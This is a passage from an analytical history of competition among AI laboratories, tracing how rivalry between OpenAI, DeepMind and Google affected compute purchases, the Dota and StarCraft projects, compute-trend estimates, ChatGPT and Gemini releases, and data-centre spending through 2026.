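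The evidence about motives is much better than for Go. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left in 2018, later sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the case made many internal messages public. But each side chose what to publish. OpenAI (2024) released a large collection, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, to answer one of Musk's court filings, and blacked out some passages. DeepMind was not a party to the case, so there is far more evidence of what OpenAI thought about DeepMind than the reverse. OpenAI's leaders also wrote many of the messages to Musk, a donor who worried about DeepMind, so they had a reason to stress the rivalry when they wanted money.

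### Google as the rival

In a May 2015 email to Musk, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a nonprofit "Manhattan Project", and OpenAI announced itself that December. This is the clearest case in the record of rivalry bringing new money into the field, because Altman named Google as the rival before OpenAI had a budget to justify. Not all of OpenAI's talent was new to the field, though. It hired some of its researchers from Google, including Ilya Sutskever, who led its research.

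In February 2016, about three weeks after DeepMind announced AlphaGo, Musk wrote to Sutskever that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" was rising every year. He thought the chance would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years, and that it was better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. He wanted OpenAI to work with more urgency, hire the best people in the world and achieve something significant within six to nine months, so that talented researchers would take notice.

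Sutskever replied that the field still lacked key ideas, that these came from top people, and that large computer clusters helped but mattered less. Fear of DeepMind therefore led to pressure to hire people and produce a visible result, but not yet to a plan to buy much more computing power.

### From 600 GPUs to 5,000

Sixteen months later Sutskever had changed his mind about computing power. In an update to Musk on 12 June 2017, he explained that a large cluster used to let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but could not speed up a single large one. Several research groups had recently learned to combine hundreds of GPUs and CPUs, so a laboratory could run an experiment a hundred times larger in about the same time. He estimated that 95 percent of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had grown by a factor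 of 10 to 100.

Dota was Sutskever's main example of the need for more computing power. Each experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores, even though it covered only a one-on-one version of the game and used very small neural networks. The full five-on-five game would need experiments at least ten times larger. Sutskever wanted ten times as many GPUs within one or two months. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to make sure computing power was not a constraint.

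On 12 July Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had about 100,000 GPUs and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. He believed DeepMind gave each researcher 50 GPUs for exploratory work and had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo. OpenAI had 600, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. His figures for the other companies were an outsider's estimates in a message asking for money. The message also predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, which did not happen.

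Greg Brockman, another co-founder, met Musk the next day and texted that Musk had told them to do what they needed to do about GPUs. Competition may well have made this decision easier. But it probably did not make the request larger, because Sutskever had already asked for a tenfold increase in June, mainly for Dota, and the July plan was for a little over eightfold.

There is better evidence that rivalry affected the timing. Sutskever expected AI hardware to become ten times faster every year for the next four or five years. If he was right, a laboratory with no competitors could have waited a year and run the same experiments for perhaps a tenth of the cost. But first on his list of what OpenAI needed was the best AI results each year, which it could not achieve by waiting. OpenAI might not have waited even without rivals, though, because researchers without rivals are also impatient.

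He also suggested getting exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras, which he thought would put OpenAI far ahead. The deal would have helped OpenAI partly by keeping the chips from everyone else, so it would have advanced the frontier less than it helped OpenAI.

Sutskever's 95 percent estimate also bears on whether rivalry speeds up research in general. If nearly all progress comes from the largest experiments, returns to scale are probably increasing, in which case splitting a fixed supply of GPUs between rival firms slows research. However, Sutskever was asking for a bigger cluster when he gave the estimate, and a year earlier he had thought ideas mattered more.

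On 11 August 2017 OpenAI's bot beat the professional player Danil "Dendi" Ishutin one-on-one at The International, the annual Dota 2 championship. That night Musk called the win "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step, which was to become a for-profit company. Its leaders had been discussing the change since July. The win made it easier to ask for more money, and the step was not prompted by anything DeepMind had done that week.

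### Microsoft's discount

Microsoft had sold OpenAI much of its early computing power at a loss. In 2016, OpenAI agreed to pay $10 million for services on Microsoft's Azure cloud with a list price of $60 million, according to trial documents cited in PC Gamer's article *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now, but back in 2018 thought*. OpenAI paid $0.24 per GPU-hour instead of the list price of $1.15. Microsoft expected to lose $15 million over three years, but OpenAI was on course to use the full allowance in half that time.

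Dota was one reason OpenAI needed so much computing power. In a court document supporting Musk's side of the case, his lawyers stated that he phoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2017 to ask for more computing power at a discount for the project, and that Nadella agreed. PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2* quotes the document.

A few weeks after the August match, Altman asked Nadella for help with the five-on-five game. Altman thought it would need about $300 million of Azure services at list prices, enough to rent 10,000 GPUs for about three years at $1.15 an hour per GPU. Jason Zander, a Microsoft executive, calculated that the deal would cost Microsoft about $150 million and called it a non-starter. Altman then proposed a partnership with Microsoft's Xbox division and offered to share OpenAI's technology. The Xbox team was interested, but not enough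 to pay for the further $35 million to $50 million in Azure credits that OpenAI wanted.

Microsoft's executives discussed OpenAI again in January 2018. Nadella wrote that OpenAI was pushing AI further than any team inside Microsoft or any outside customer, but that Microsoft was only renting out discounted hardware and learning nothing from it. Harry Shum, who ran Microsoft's AI research, agreed that the arrangement made no financial sense. He added that Altman was "all about gaming and beating human champions perhaps motivated by DeepMind." In Zander's worst case, OpenAI would move to Amazon, criticise Azure publicly and then produce a major innovation that Amazon could use.

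Competition between cloud companies therefore gave Microsoft a reason to subsidise a laboratory that was competing with Google. But Microsoft accepted a projected loss of $15 million and refused one of $150 million, even though its executives were worried about Amazon. An ambitious request from a laboratory that wants to beat its rivals is thus weak evidence of how much will be spent until someone agrees to pay.

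In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. Google's cloud business had evidently been renting machines to DeepMind's main competitor, which helped OpenAI keep up with Google's own laboratory.

### From a nonprofit to a capped-profit company

OpenAI began as a nonprofit that relied on donations. According to OpenAI, its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. In July, Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and suggested it might be another reason to change course. Brockman replied that OpenAI should remain a research nonprofit until the end of the year, then become a for-profit company working on AI and hardware.

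The negotiations failed that September over who would control the company. Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares and be chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they would not create a structure that could give one person absolute control of AGI. They reminded Musk that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, and said they shared the fear. Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying. Fear of DeepMind had been a reason to raise money quickly, but it was also a reason to reject Musk's terms, which were the quickest way to raise it.

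In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He suggested joining OpenAI to Tesla, the car company he ran, but the team did not want to work there, and he resigned as co-chair in February. In December he gave OpenAI no chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google unless it changed dramatically. He thought even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, because OpenAI needed billions every year.

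In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company, which could take investors' money but limited their returns and remained under the nonprofit's control. Microsoft invested $1 billion later that year, less than two years after its executives had declined to accept a $150 million loss.

OpenAI would probably have needed investors even without competition from Google. Sutskever thought in 2017 that AGI might require up to $10 billion in hardware, a large sum to raise from donors. Competition had much more effect on how soon OpenAI needed investors, since a laboratory willing to reach AGI later could have raised less each year and waited for cheaper chips. The messages are good evidence that rivalry with Google made the change more urgent, but not of how much later it would have happened otherwise.

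### How OpenAI Five learned Dota 2

OpenAI Five was the system that played the five-on-five game. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described how they trained it almost entirely through self-play. Each of the five heroes on its team had its own copy of the same neural network, which kept a memory of what had happened earlier in the match. Training repeated the same cycle for ten months:

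1. The current network played against itself in about 80 percent of games, and against its own older versions in the rest, so that it would not forget how to beat earlier strategies.
2. It received a reward for winning, and smaller rewards for things that usually help, such as collecting gold or destroying enemy buildings. A match lasts about 45 minutes, so the final result alone would have given it very little guidance about individual decisions.
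3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm made actions more likely if they had turned out better than expected, while limiting how much the network could change at each step.

In 2018 OpenAI trained its Dota 2 system on 256 GPUs and 128,000 CPU cores, and the system played the equivalent of 180 years of Dota every day, according to PC Gamer. Most of the CPU cores ran the game itself.

OpenAI simplified Dota 2 for its system. OpenAI Five and its opponents chose from 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes, and they could not use items that let one player control several units at once. OpenAI Five also received the positions and health of visible units as numbers instead of reading them from a screen.

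In August 2018 OpenAI Five won two games against a strong team that included the professional player MoonMeander, then lost a third after viewers deliberately picked bad heroes for it. Later that month it lost both its games against professional teams at The International. OpenAI kept training it, and in April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. It then played 7,257 games against members of the public and won 99.4 percent of them.

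Altman had told Musk in December 2018 that the final contest would be an unrestricted game, but the match against OG was still limited to 17 heroes. OpenAI then ended the public contests, having reached the goal that would impress outsiders but not the harder technical goal of playing the unrestricted game.

### How AlphaStar learned StarCraft II

DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players by predicting their actions in a large public collection of recorded games, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. This alone made it better than 84 percent of human players. Learning without human examples would have been very hard, because there are about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and a player has to carry out thousands of actions correctly before a new strategy succeeds.

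Self-play alone also works badly in StarCraft, because one strategy may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. A system playing only against its latest version can go round this circle indefinitely. DeepMind's answer was a league of many agents, most of which existed to make a few others stronger:

- The main agents tried to beat everyone, and played most often against the opponents they found hardest.
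- The main exploiters played only against the current main agents, looking for weaknesses.
- The league exploiters looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

For 44 days, DeepMind trained twelve agents at a time, each on 32 TPUs (Google's AI chips). The league produced almost 900 different players.

An earlier version of AlphaStar had appeared in January 2019, after each agent had trained for 14 days on 16 TPUs, according to bit-tech. It won ten games against the professionals Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, then lost a live game to Komincz. It could play only Protoss, one of the game's three races. In the ten games it won, it could see all visible parts of the map at once, without moving a camera as a human must. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a final system that used a camera, played all three races and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds.

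DeepMind then entered AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's official server, under anonymous accounts. It reached the top league, Grandmaster, with all three races and ranked above 99.8 percent of players. Opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar, so these games did not test whether people could learn to exploit it over repeated matches. The public games against OpenAI Five did allow this, and 29 teams found ways to win. AlphaStar played a more complete version of its game, but unlike OpenAI Five, it never beat a reigning world champion in an official match.

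### Lessons about scale

The Dota project gave OpenAI good evidence that an existing method could go much further with more computing power. Berner and colleagues used a known learning algorithm and put most of their effort into running it at very large scale. Training on more games at once sped up learning, but less than proportionally. Sutskever had expected the five-on-five game to need experiments at least ten times larger than the one-on-one game, and the final training run used about 110 times as much compute as the one-on-one bot.

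Much of that compute went into training OpenAI Five while its design was still changing. OpenAI often revised the network or the rules it trained under, and about every two weeks the team transferred what the old network had learned into a new one instead of starting again. After the match against OG, the team trained a new system from scratch with the final design. It used about a fifth of the compute and won 98 percent of its games against the original. A second laboratory that knew the final design could therefore have matched OpenAI Five with much less compute, as happened in Go after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero.

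AlphaStar depended more on new ideas and human examples. Vinyals and colleagues tested simplified versions on a single map. The system reached an Elo rating of 149 with no human data, 936 after imitation alone, and 1,540 when reinforcement learning used the human data throughout. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. More chips would presumably have helped the version without human data, but at this scale it was far behind.

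A laboratory in a race would spend its money differently depending on which of these lessons it drew. Brockman wrote to Musk in January 2018 that Dota and AlphaGo had validated self-play as a path to more general AI, and proposed building custom chips and a huge data centre. A laboratory that drew its lessons from AlphaStar might have spent more on collecting human data.

### Why these games

Both laboratories had scientific reasons for choosing their games. Researchers had held StarCraft competitions for about a decade before AlphaStar, and the best programs, which relied on handwritten rules or superhuman speed, still played well below the best humans. StarCraft was an obvious next problem after Go. It also combines hidden information, long-term planning and a vast choice of actions, which DeepMind thought made it closer to problems outside games.

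Sutskever gave a similar reason for OpenAI. In June 2017 he told Musk that self-play always supplies an opponent of the right strength, so a system can improve without limit and learn complex strategies from simple rules. Altman later wrote that the Dota project would end with a final tournament, after which OpenAI would consider one branch of reinforcement learning complete and use another to try to solve the one-on-one game again.

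Shum's guess about DeepMind is limited evidence of OpenAI's motive. He did not work at OpenAI, and he and his colleague Eric Horvitz inferred different motives from what OpenAI had asked Microsoft to fund. In the same discussion, Horvitz guessed that the Dota work came from Musk's wish to warn people about AI's power by showing how it could crush humans.

Brockman gave better evidence that OpenAI measured itself against DeepMind when he told Musk in January 2018 that the previous five years had seen two major demonstrations of working AI systems, DeepMind's AlphaZero and OpenAI's one-on-one Dota bot. He was defending OpenAI's record to a dissatisfied donor, but he clearly expected Musk to judge that record against DeepMind's.

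The laboratories most likely chose the kind of game for scientific reasons, and publicity and rivalry probably had more influence on how they presented the results. The research did not require OpenAI to play a famous professional on a stage. Musk wanted a result that would attract talent, and in July 2017 he and Brockman discussed how to announce the bot around The International. The tournament took place every August, so OpenAI had a deadline regardless of how close DeepMind was to a result.

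The contest also differed from a patent race because each laboratory could be first at its own game. DeepMind released StarCraft II as a research environment in August 2017, the month of OpenAI's first Dota victory, and must have begun preparing it well before then. No public document shows that either laboratory changed the date of a match or a training run because of the other's progress. Because they worked on separate games, the laboratories also duplicated less of each other's work than two teams on the same game would have.

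### The compute trend and AlphaGo Zero

Many people argue that game-playing systems pushed the scale of AI training to an extraordinary peak in these years. Their main evidence is OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as "AI and Compute". OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is about a tenfold increase every year. It grew by a factor of more than 300,000 between AlexNet, an image-recognition system, and AlphaGo Zero. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that such growth would soon become unaffordable.

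AlphaGo Zero is important to this trend because it comes near the end and used so much compute. Multiplying OpenAI's estimate for AlexNet by 300,000 gives about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how much compute AI developers use, currently lists a figure more than 200 times smaller.

| System | Date in the table | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
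| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Google's translation system | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10²¹ |
| OpenAI's one-on-one Dota bot | August 2017 | 6.0 × 10²⁰ |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 6.5 × 10²⁰ |
| AlphaStar | October 2019 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| OpenAI Five | December 2019 | 6.7 × 10²² |
| Meena, a Google chatbot | January 2020 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ |

The two figures almost certainly measure different things. AlphaGo Zero used compute both to play games against itself and to train its network on the resulting positions. Playing took far more compute because the program searched many continuations before every move. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre estimated that each self-play move took 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training the network on that move took 10¹¹ FLOP, about 1/540 as much.

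DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero gives enough detail to check this. In its longest run, the network learned from 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, or about 6.3 billion positions. At 10¹¹ FLOP each, this comes to 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, very close to the figure in Epoch AI's table. The program also played 29 million games against itself. If a game lasted 150 to 200 moves, playing them took 2.3 to 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which agrees with OpenAI's figure within its stated margin of error of a factor of two to three.

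The smaller figure thus appears to leave out the self-play games. Epoch AI's guide to these calculations, *Estimation*, recommends multiplying the operations for one training example by the number of examples, and has no special rule for self-play. Epoch AI must have used a much larger figure earlier, because in 2024 it treated AlphaGo Zero as an outlier. At 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, AlphaGo Zero would have been only the fifth largest system in the current table when it was released. Epoch AI's *Changelog* does not mention the revision.

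The larger figure better measures what DeepMind spent, since AlphaGo Zero could not have learned without those games. The Joint Research Centre also concluded that regulators should count the games, because the system being trained generated the positions, which would be of little use for training another system. Whether to count the games matters much less for OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which did not search through possible continuations before acting. Counting them roughly doubles AlphaStar's total, since about half of each agent's TPUs were playing games, judging by a passage from the paper's methods quoted by gwern, a writer on AI.

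### Whether games produced a compute peak

In 2024, Epoch AI left AlphaGo Zero and the closely related AlphaGo Master out of its main estimate of the frontier trend in compute. It argued that they distorted the trend and were atypical because most of their compute went into simulating games. After a slowdown in 2018, the compute of the ten largest models grew 3.3-fold a year with both systems included and 4.2-fold without them. Growth slowed around 2018 either way, so the fast growth OpenAI had measured did not last, but including AlphaGo Zero exaggerates the slowdown.

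Compute use was already rising rapidly before 2017 in research unrelated to games, and AlphaGo Zero extended that rise. OpenAI estimated that Google's translation system of September 2016 used about 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which means a doubling every 3.5 months. That estimate is rough, since OpenAI multiplied it by about 32 to allow for the extra data in the commercial version. But by November 2016, a Google experiment in designing neural networks automatically had used more than 3,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which still means a doubling every four months or slightly longer.

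OpenAI attributed the rise mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Epoch AI suggested, without much confidence, that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so developers could scale up quickly once they saw that scaling worked, until they needed large dedicated clusters. Both explanations allow for fast growth without a race, although a race could have made companies more willing to pay.

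The timing is evidence against rivalry as the cause of the peak in compute. If the compute used for self-play games is included, AlphaGo Zero used more than twice as much in 2017 as OpenAI Five had used by 2019, and more than any other system in Epoch AI's table until GPT-3. DeepMind had no close competitor at Go by 2017, since Facebook had taken its strongest Go program offline more than a year earlier. OpenAI was still asking for its first few thousand GPUs at the time.

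On Epoch AI's narrower count, OpenAI Five did set a clear record. The table dates OpenAI Five by its paper's publication, but training ended in April 2019, when the largest earlier system was an image classifier with about an eighth as much compute. Rivalry with DeepMind probably contributed something to the record, by helping to prompt OpenAI's founding and making its leaders want results sooner. The lead did not last long. Meena passed OpenAI Five in January 2020, and four months later GPT-3 used nearly three times as much compute as AlphaStar.

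## Chatbots: Google, OpenAI and the race for general models, 2020 to 2026

The largest training runs moved from games to language with GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. Four months earlier, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, had found that using ten times as much compute to train a language model cut its average error in predicting text by about 11 percent, a pattern that held over several orders of magnitude. An executive deciding whether to pay for a larger run could now estimate how much better the model would predict text, though not what new abilities it would have.

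Text also had practical advantages. The internet held vast amounts of it, so developers did not have to use compute to simulate millions of matches. And one model could translate, summarise, answer questions and write code, all of which customers would pay for. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020 and soon began charging them. These advantages would have attracted a laboratory even if it had no competitors.

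The move to general models made rivalry more direct, however. DeepMind and OpenAI had each been able to win at a different game, but firms that build general models compete for the same customers, and their models are scored on the same tests.

### What Google had built by 2022

Google was not behind in research when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had described its Meena chatbot in January 2020, and in May 2021 it announced LaMDA, a model for open-ended conversation. Training LaMDA took about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3. Google then trained it further on conversations that people had rated for quality and safety, and taught it to look up facts. In April 2022 Google described PaLM, a language model trained with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. DeepMind, which Google still ran as a separate laboratory, had also built large language models.

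Google gave the public little access to its chatbots. From August 2022, small groups could try LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen, which offered only a few fixed demonstrations. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report of March 2023, two of the engineers behind Meena and LaMDA, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had asked to show their chatbot publicly and to build it into Google's voice assistant. Executives refused, saying the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Shazeer and De Freitas left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI.

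Fear of rivals probably influenced when OpenAI released ChatGPT. *The New York Times* reported in February 2023 that some of OpenAI's leaders had worried that a competitor would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready. Staff put ChatGPT together in about two weeks from a model OpenAI already had. GPT-4 had finished its initial training in August 2022 and came out in March 2023. The worry may therefore have given users a good chatbot a few months sooner, but it did not produce the research behind it.

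### Search profits or fear of errors

Google had a financial reason to hold LaMDA back. Search advertising brought in about $162 billion in 2022, 57 percent of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and people who get a direct answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on advertisements. This fits the replacement effect, in which a firm with a profitable product has less to gain from making it obsolete. Chatbots were also expensive to run. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters in early 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search.

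Google's managers gave a different reason. At a staff meeting in December 2022, according to CNBC, its head of AI, Jeff Dean, argued that Google had much more reputation to lose than a small start-up, so it had to move more cautiously. There were technical grounds for caution, as LaMDA's developers had reported that the model was still worse than people at giving safe answers and at sticking to facts that a source could confirm. Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta (Facebook's parent company) had withdrawn the public demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days of complaints about invented facts and references.

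Google's handling of Imagen, a system that generates pictures from text, helps separate the two explanations, because an image generator takes almost no traffic from a search engine. Google described Imagen in May 2022 but withheld it too, citing possible misuse and prejudice in its training data. Concern about errors and reputation therefore explains at least part of the restraint.

The timing of the change fits the replacement effect better. LaMDA had not become much more reliable between November 2022 and February 2023, when Google announced that it would release a chatbot based on it, but now a competitor might take the search business anyway. But ChatGPT had also shown that millions of people would tolerate a chatbot that made things up, so releasing one was less of a risk to Google's reputation.

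The replacement effect, as Arrow described it, weakens the incentive to invent. There is little sign of that at Google, which trained PaLM at great expense when no comparable rival product was on the market. The company kept doing research but held back releases. Most likely, managers were sincerely worried about errors, and the profits from search gave them no reason to overrule those worries. The two explanations overlap, because an established company has a trusted name to lose and a newcomer does not yet have one.

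### Google's code red

In late 2022 Google declared a "code red" because it feared ChatGPT would damage its search business (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). The first result was Bard, a chatbot that ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. Google announced it on 6 February 2023 and opened it to people in the United States and Britain on 21 March, sixteen weeks after ChatGPT appeared. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day, although investors may also have been reacting to the chatbot Microsoft had just added to its search engine.

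Bard is the clearest example from these years of a company releasing a system earlier because of a rival. Google had announced the underlying model almost two years before and had shown no sign of offering it to everyone. The release looked like a sudden advance to people outside the company, although Google's best system was no better than before.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI laboratory, and put Demis Hassabis in charge. The two had been training separate language models on chips from the same company. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expected a single team with all of Google's computing power to make faster progress. Competition from other firms had thus led Google to stop its own laboratories from competing with each other. Without a larger budget, a merger speeds up research only by ending duplicated work or through increasing returns to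 scale, and Google's managers evidently expected at least one of these.

The merged laboratory produced Gemini, which Google announced in December 2023, nearly nine months after GPT-4. According to Albergotti (2025), in *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3*, Google chose to train the model on text, images and video together from the start, while racing to answer ChatGPT. The rivalry therefore seems to have pushed Google to build one flagship model quickly, without determining how the model would work.

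It is less clear that Gemini advanced the frontier. MIT Technology Review's *Google DeepMind’s new Gemini model looks amazing* (2023) reported that it beat GPT-4 on 30 of 32 tests, but by thin margins, and did little that was new. Google also announced the most powerful version before it was ready for release, and held it until early 2024 for safety checks. A company that catches up with the leader does not advance the frontier, though it may make the leader work harder.

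The worry about errors was well founded. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*, reported that Gemini drew Vikings and Nazis as black in early 2024, because Google had overcorrected in trying to prevent offensive pictures, and later suggested glue as a pizza topping. Neither mistake damaged its popularity for long. By late 2025 the Gemini app had 650 million monthly users, compared with ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users.

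### OpenAI's code red

Three years after ChatGPT's release, Google and OpenAI had reversed positions. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and it ranked first among 147 tracked models, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*. Thirteen days later Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI. In an internal memo he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

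In his "code red" memo, Sam Altman prioritized adapting ChatGPT to each user, generating better images, and making the chatbot faster and more reliable, according to MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025). To free staff for this, he delayed work on advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant called Pulse. Schechner, Jin and Hagey report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that he also wanted to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks.

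| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| 12 November 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro |
| 1 December 2025 | Altman declares the code red |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 |
| 16 December 2025 | OpenAI releases a new image generator |
| 16 January 2026 | OpenAI announces that it will test advertising in ChatGPT |
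| 11 February 2026 | The code red is still in force |

GPT-5.2 came out 29 days after GPT-5.1, whereas GPT-5.1 had come out 97 days after GPT-5. The model already existed when OpenAI declared the code red, ten days before the release. OpenAI's executives said in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) that selected customers had been testing it for several weeks. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer and business products, added that the company had worked on it for many months, and that the code red had helped with the release but was not why it came out that week.

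Press reports gave rivals more of the credit. BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week* cited a report by The Verge that OpenAI had planned to release the model later in December but moved it forward because of its competitors. The accounts conflict about the date but agree that the model was nearly ready. Even if The Verge was right, the code red brought the release forward by at most about three weeks. GPT-5.2 was a large improvement. On OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, it matched or beat human experts 70.9 percent of the time, compared with 38.8 percent for GPT-5 and 53.3 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. But OpenAI had trained it before the code red, so those gains are not evidence of what the code red achieved.

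OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that a big part of the code red was making models improve faster in a few areas (Fortune, 2025). Most of these areas were close to the product, though. According to Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, the memo called for more use of "user signals", or feedback from people's behaviour, and for a place at the top of LM Arena, a public ranking in which users choose the better of two answers. A company can climb such a ranking by making its answers more pleasant without making the model more capable. Schechner and colleagues saw Altman as taking a side in a long-standing disagreement inside OpenAI over whether to prioritise popularity with consumers or ambitious research.

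Gemini 3's larger effect on research may have been what OpenAI learned from it. Google credited some of the model's improvement to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Many people in the industry had thought that further work on this stage would bring little improvement. Altman later told *TIME* that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be on pretraining, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026).

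The disruption to other projects was modest. Advertising returned after about six and a half weeks, in an announcement covered by Goldman (2026) in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*. OpenAI had meant to end the code red in late January, but in February Simo said it would hopefully end with the release of a new model, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red*. OpenAI had declared code reds before. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, described them as a way to concentrate effort on one subject. Kahn and colleagues reported that earlier ones had dealt with the Chinese company DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude.

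The code red was aimed at Google's chatbot, but Anthropic was gaining in a different market, software for programmers and businesses. During 2026 OpenAI planned another change of direction, toward coding tools and business customers, which CTech's *Code red* attributed to Anthropic's success. OpenAI also wound down Sora. Bloomberg had listed autonomous AI agents among the projects that Altman delayed in December, and Anthropic was overtaking OpenAI in agents that write code. OpenAI had not ignored coding, since GPT-5.2 was good at it, but competing with Google does seem to have drawn its attention away from Anthropic.

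### Spending on chips and buildings

The largest technology companies spent far more after ChatGPT's release, but the increase wasn't immediate. The table shows their capital spending, which covers equipment and buildings, in billions of dollars from their annual accounts. Microsoft's financial year ends in June. Meta's figures include payments on some leases, unlike Microsoft's.

| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
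|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 |
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 |
| Meta | 32 | 28 | 39 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 |
| Total | 151 | 141 | 219 | 360 |

Not all of this spending went on AI. Amazon's figures include warehouses, and the total fell in 2023 mainly because Amazon had overbuilt them during the pandemic. Alphabet's spending rose by only about 2 percent in 2023, the year after Google declared its code red, although more of it went on servers and less on offices. Google first responded to ChatGPT by reassigning existing staff and machines, and the large increase in spending came a year later. Data centres take time to plan and build, so rivalry could still have caused the increase despite the delay.

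Spending continued to grow in 2026. In July, Alphabet raised its forecast for the year from $190 billion to about $205 billion, according to Mathur (2026) in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. That is more than six times what it spent in 2022. At the start of the year, Amazon had forecast about $200 billion and Meta between $115 billion and $135 billion.

Executives have linked the spending to fear of falling behind. In July 2024 Pichai told investors that underinvesting was a much greater risk than overinvesting, since Google could find other uses for spare data centres. Mark Zuckerberg said in a September 2025 interview that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk for Meta. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who began running Google DeepMind in August 2026, called being at the frontier "priority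 zero". Executives have a reason to talk this way when they need to justify huge bills. But they also have a reason not to tell shareholders that they may be wasting money, so Zuckerberg's remark is fairly good evidence of that fear.

Customer demand is the main alternative explanation. Alphabet's cloud business had $240 billion of signed orders at the end of 2025, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google all said that year that they could not supply as much computing power as customers wanted. A company with no rivals would also build data centres for customers who had promised to pay.

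However, some of that demand comes from the race itself. Microsoft disclosed in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion in contracted future business. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. If OpenAI and Anthropic order more chips because they fear each other, Microsoft and Google record this as customer demand, so we cannot tell from their accounts how much they would have spent without rivalry.

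Returns to scale could also explain the spending. If a larger training run reliably gives a better model, a monopolist would want larger runs too, but it could wait for cheaper chips. Demand and scaling probably explain why the companies wanted to spend very large sums at some point, and rivalry explains more about why they would not wait. How much rivalry sped up the improvement of models is harder to estimate, because several companies ordering at once also push up the prices of chips, electricity and construction.

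### Bidding for researchers

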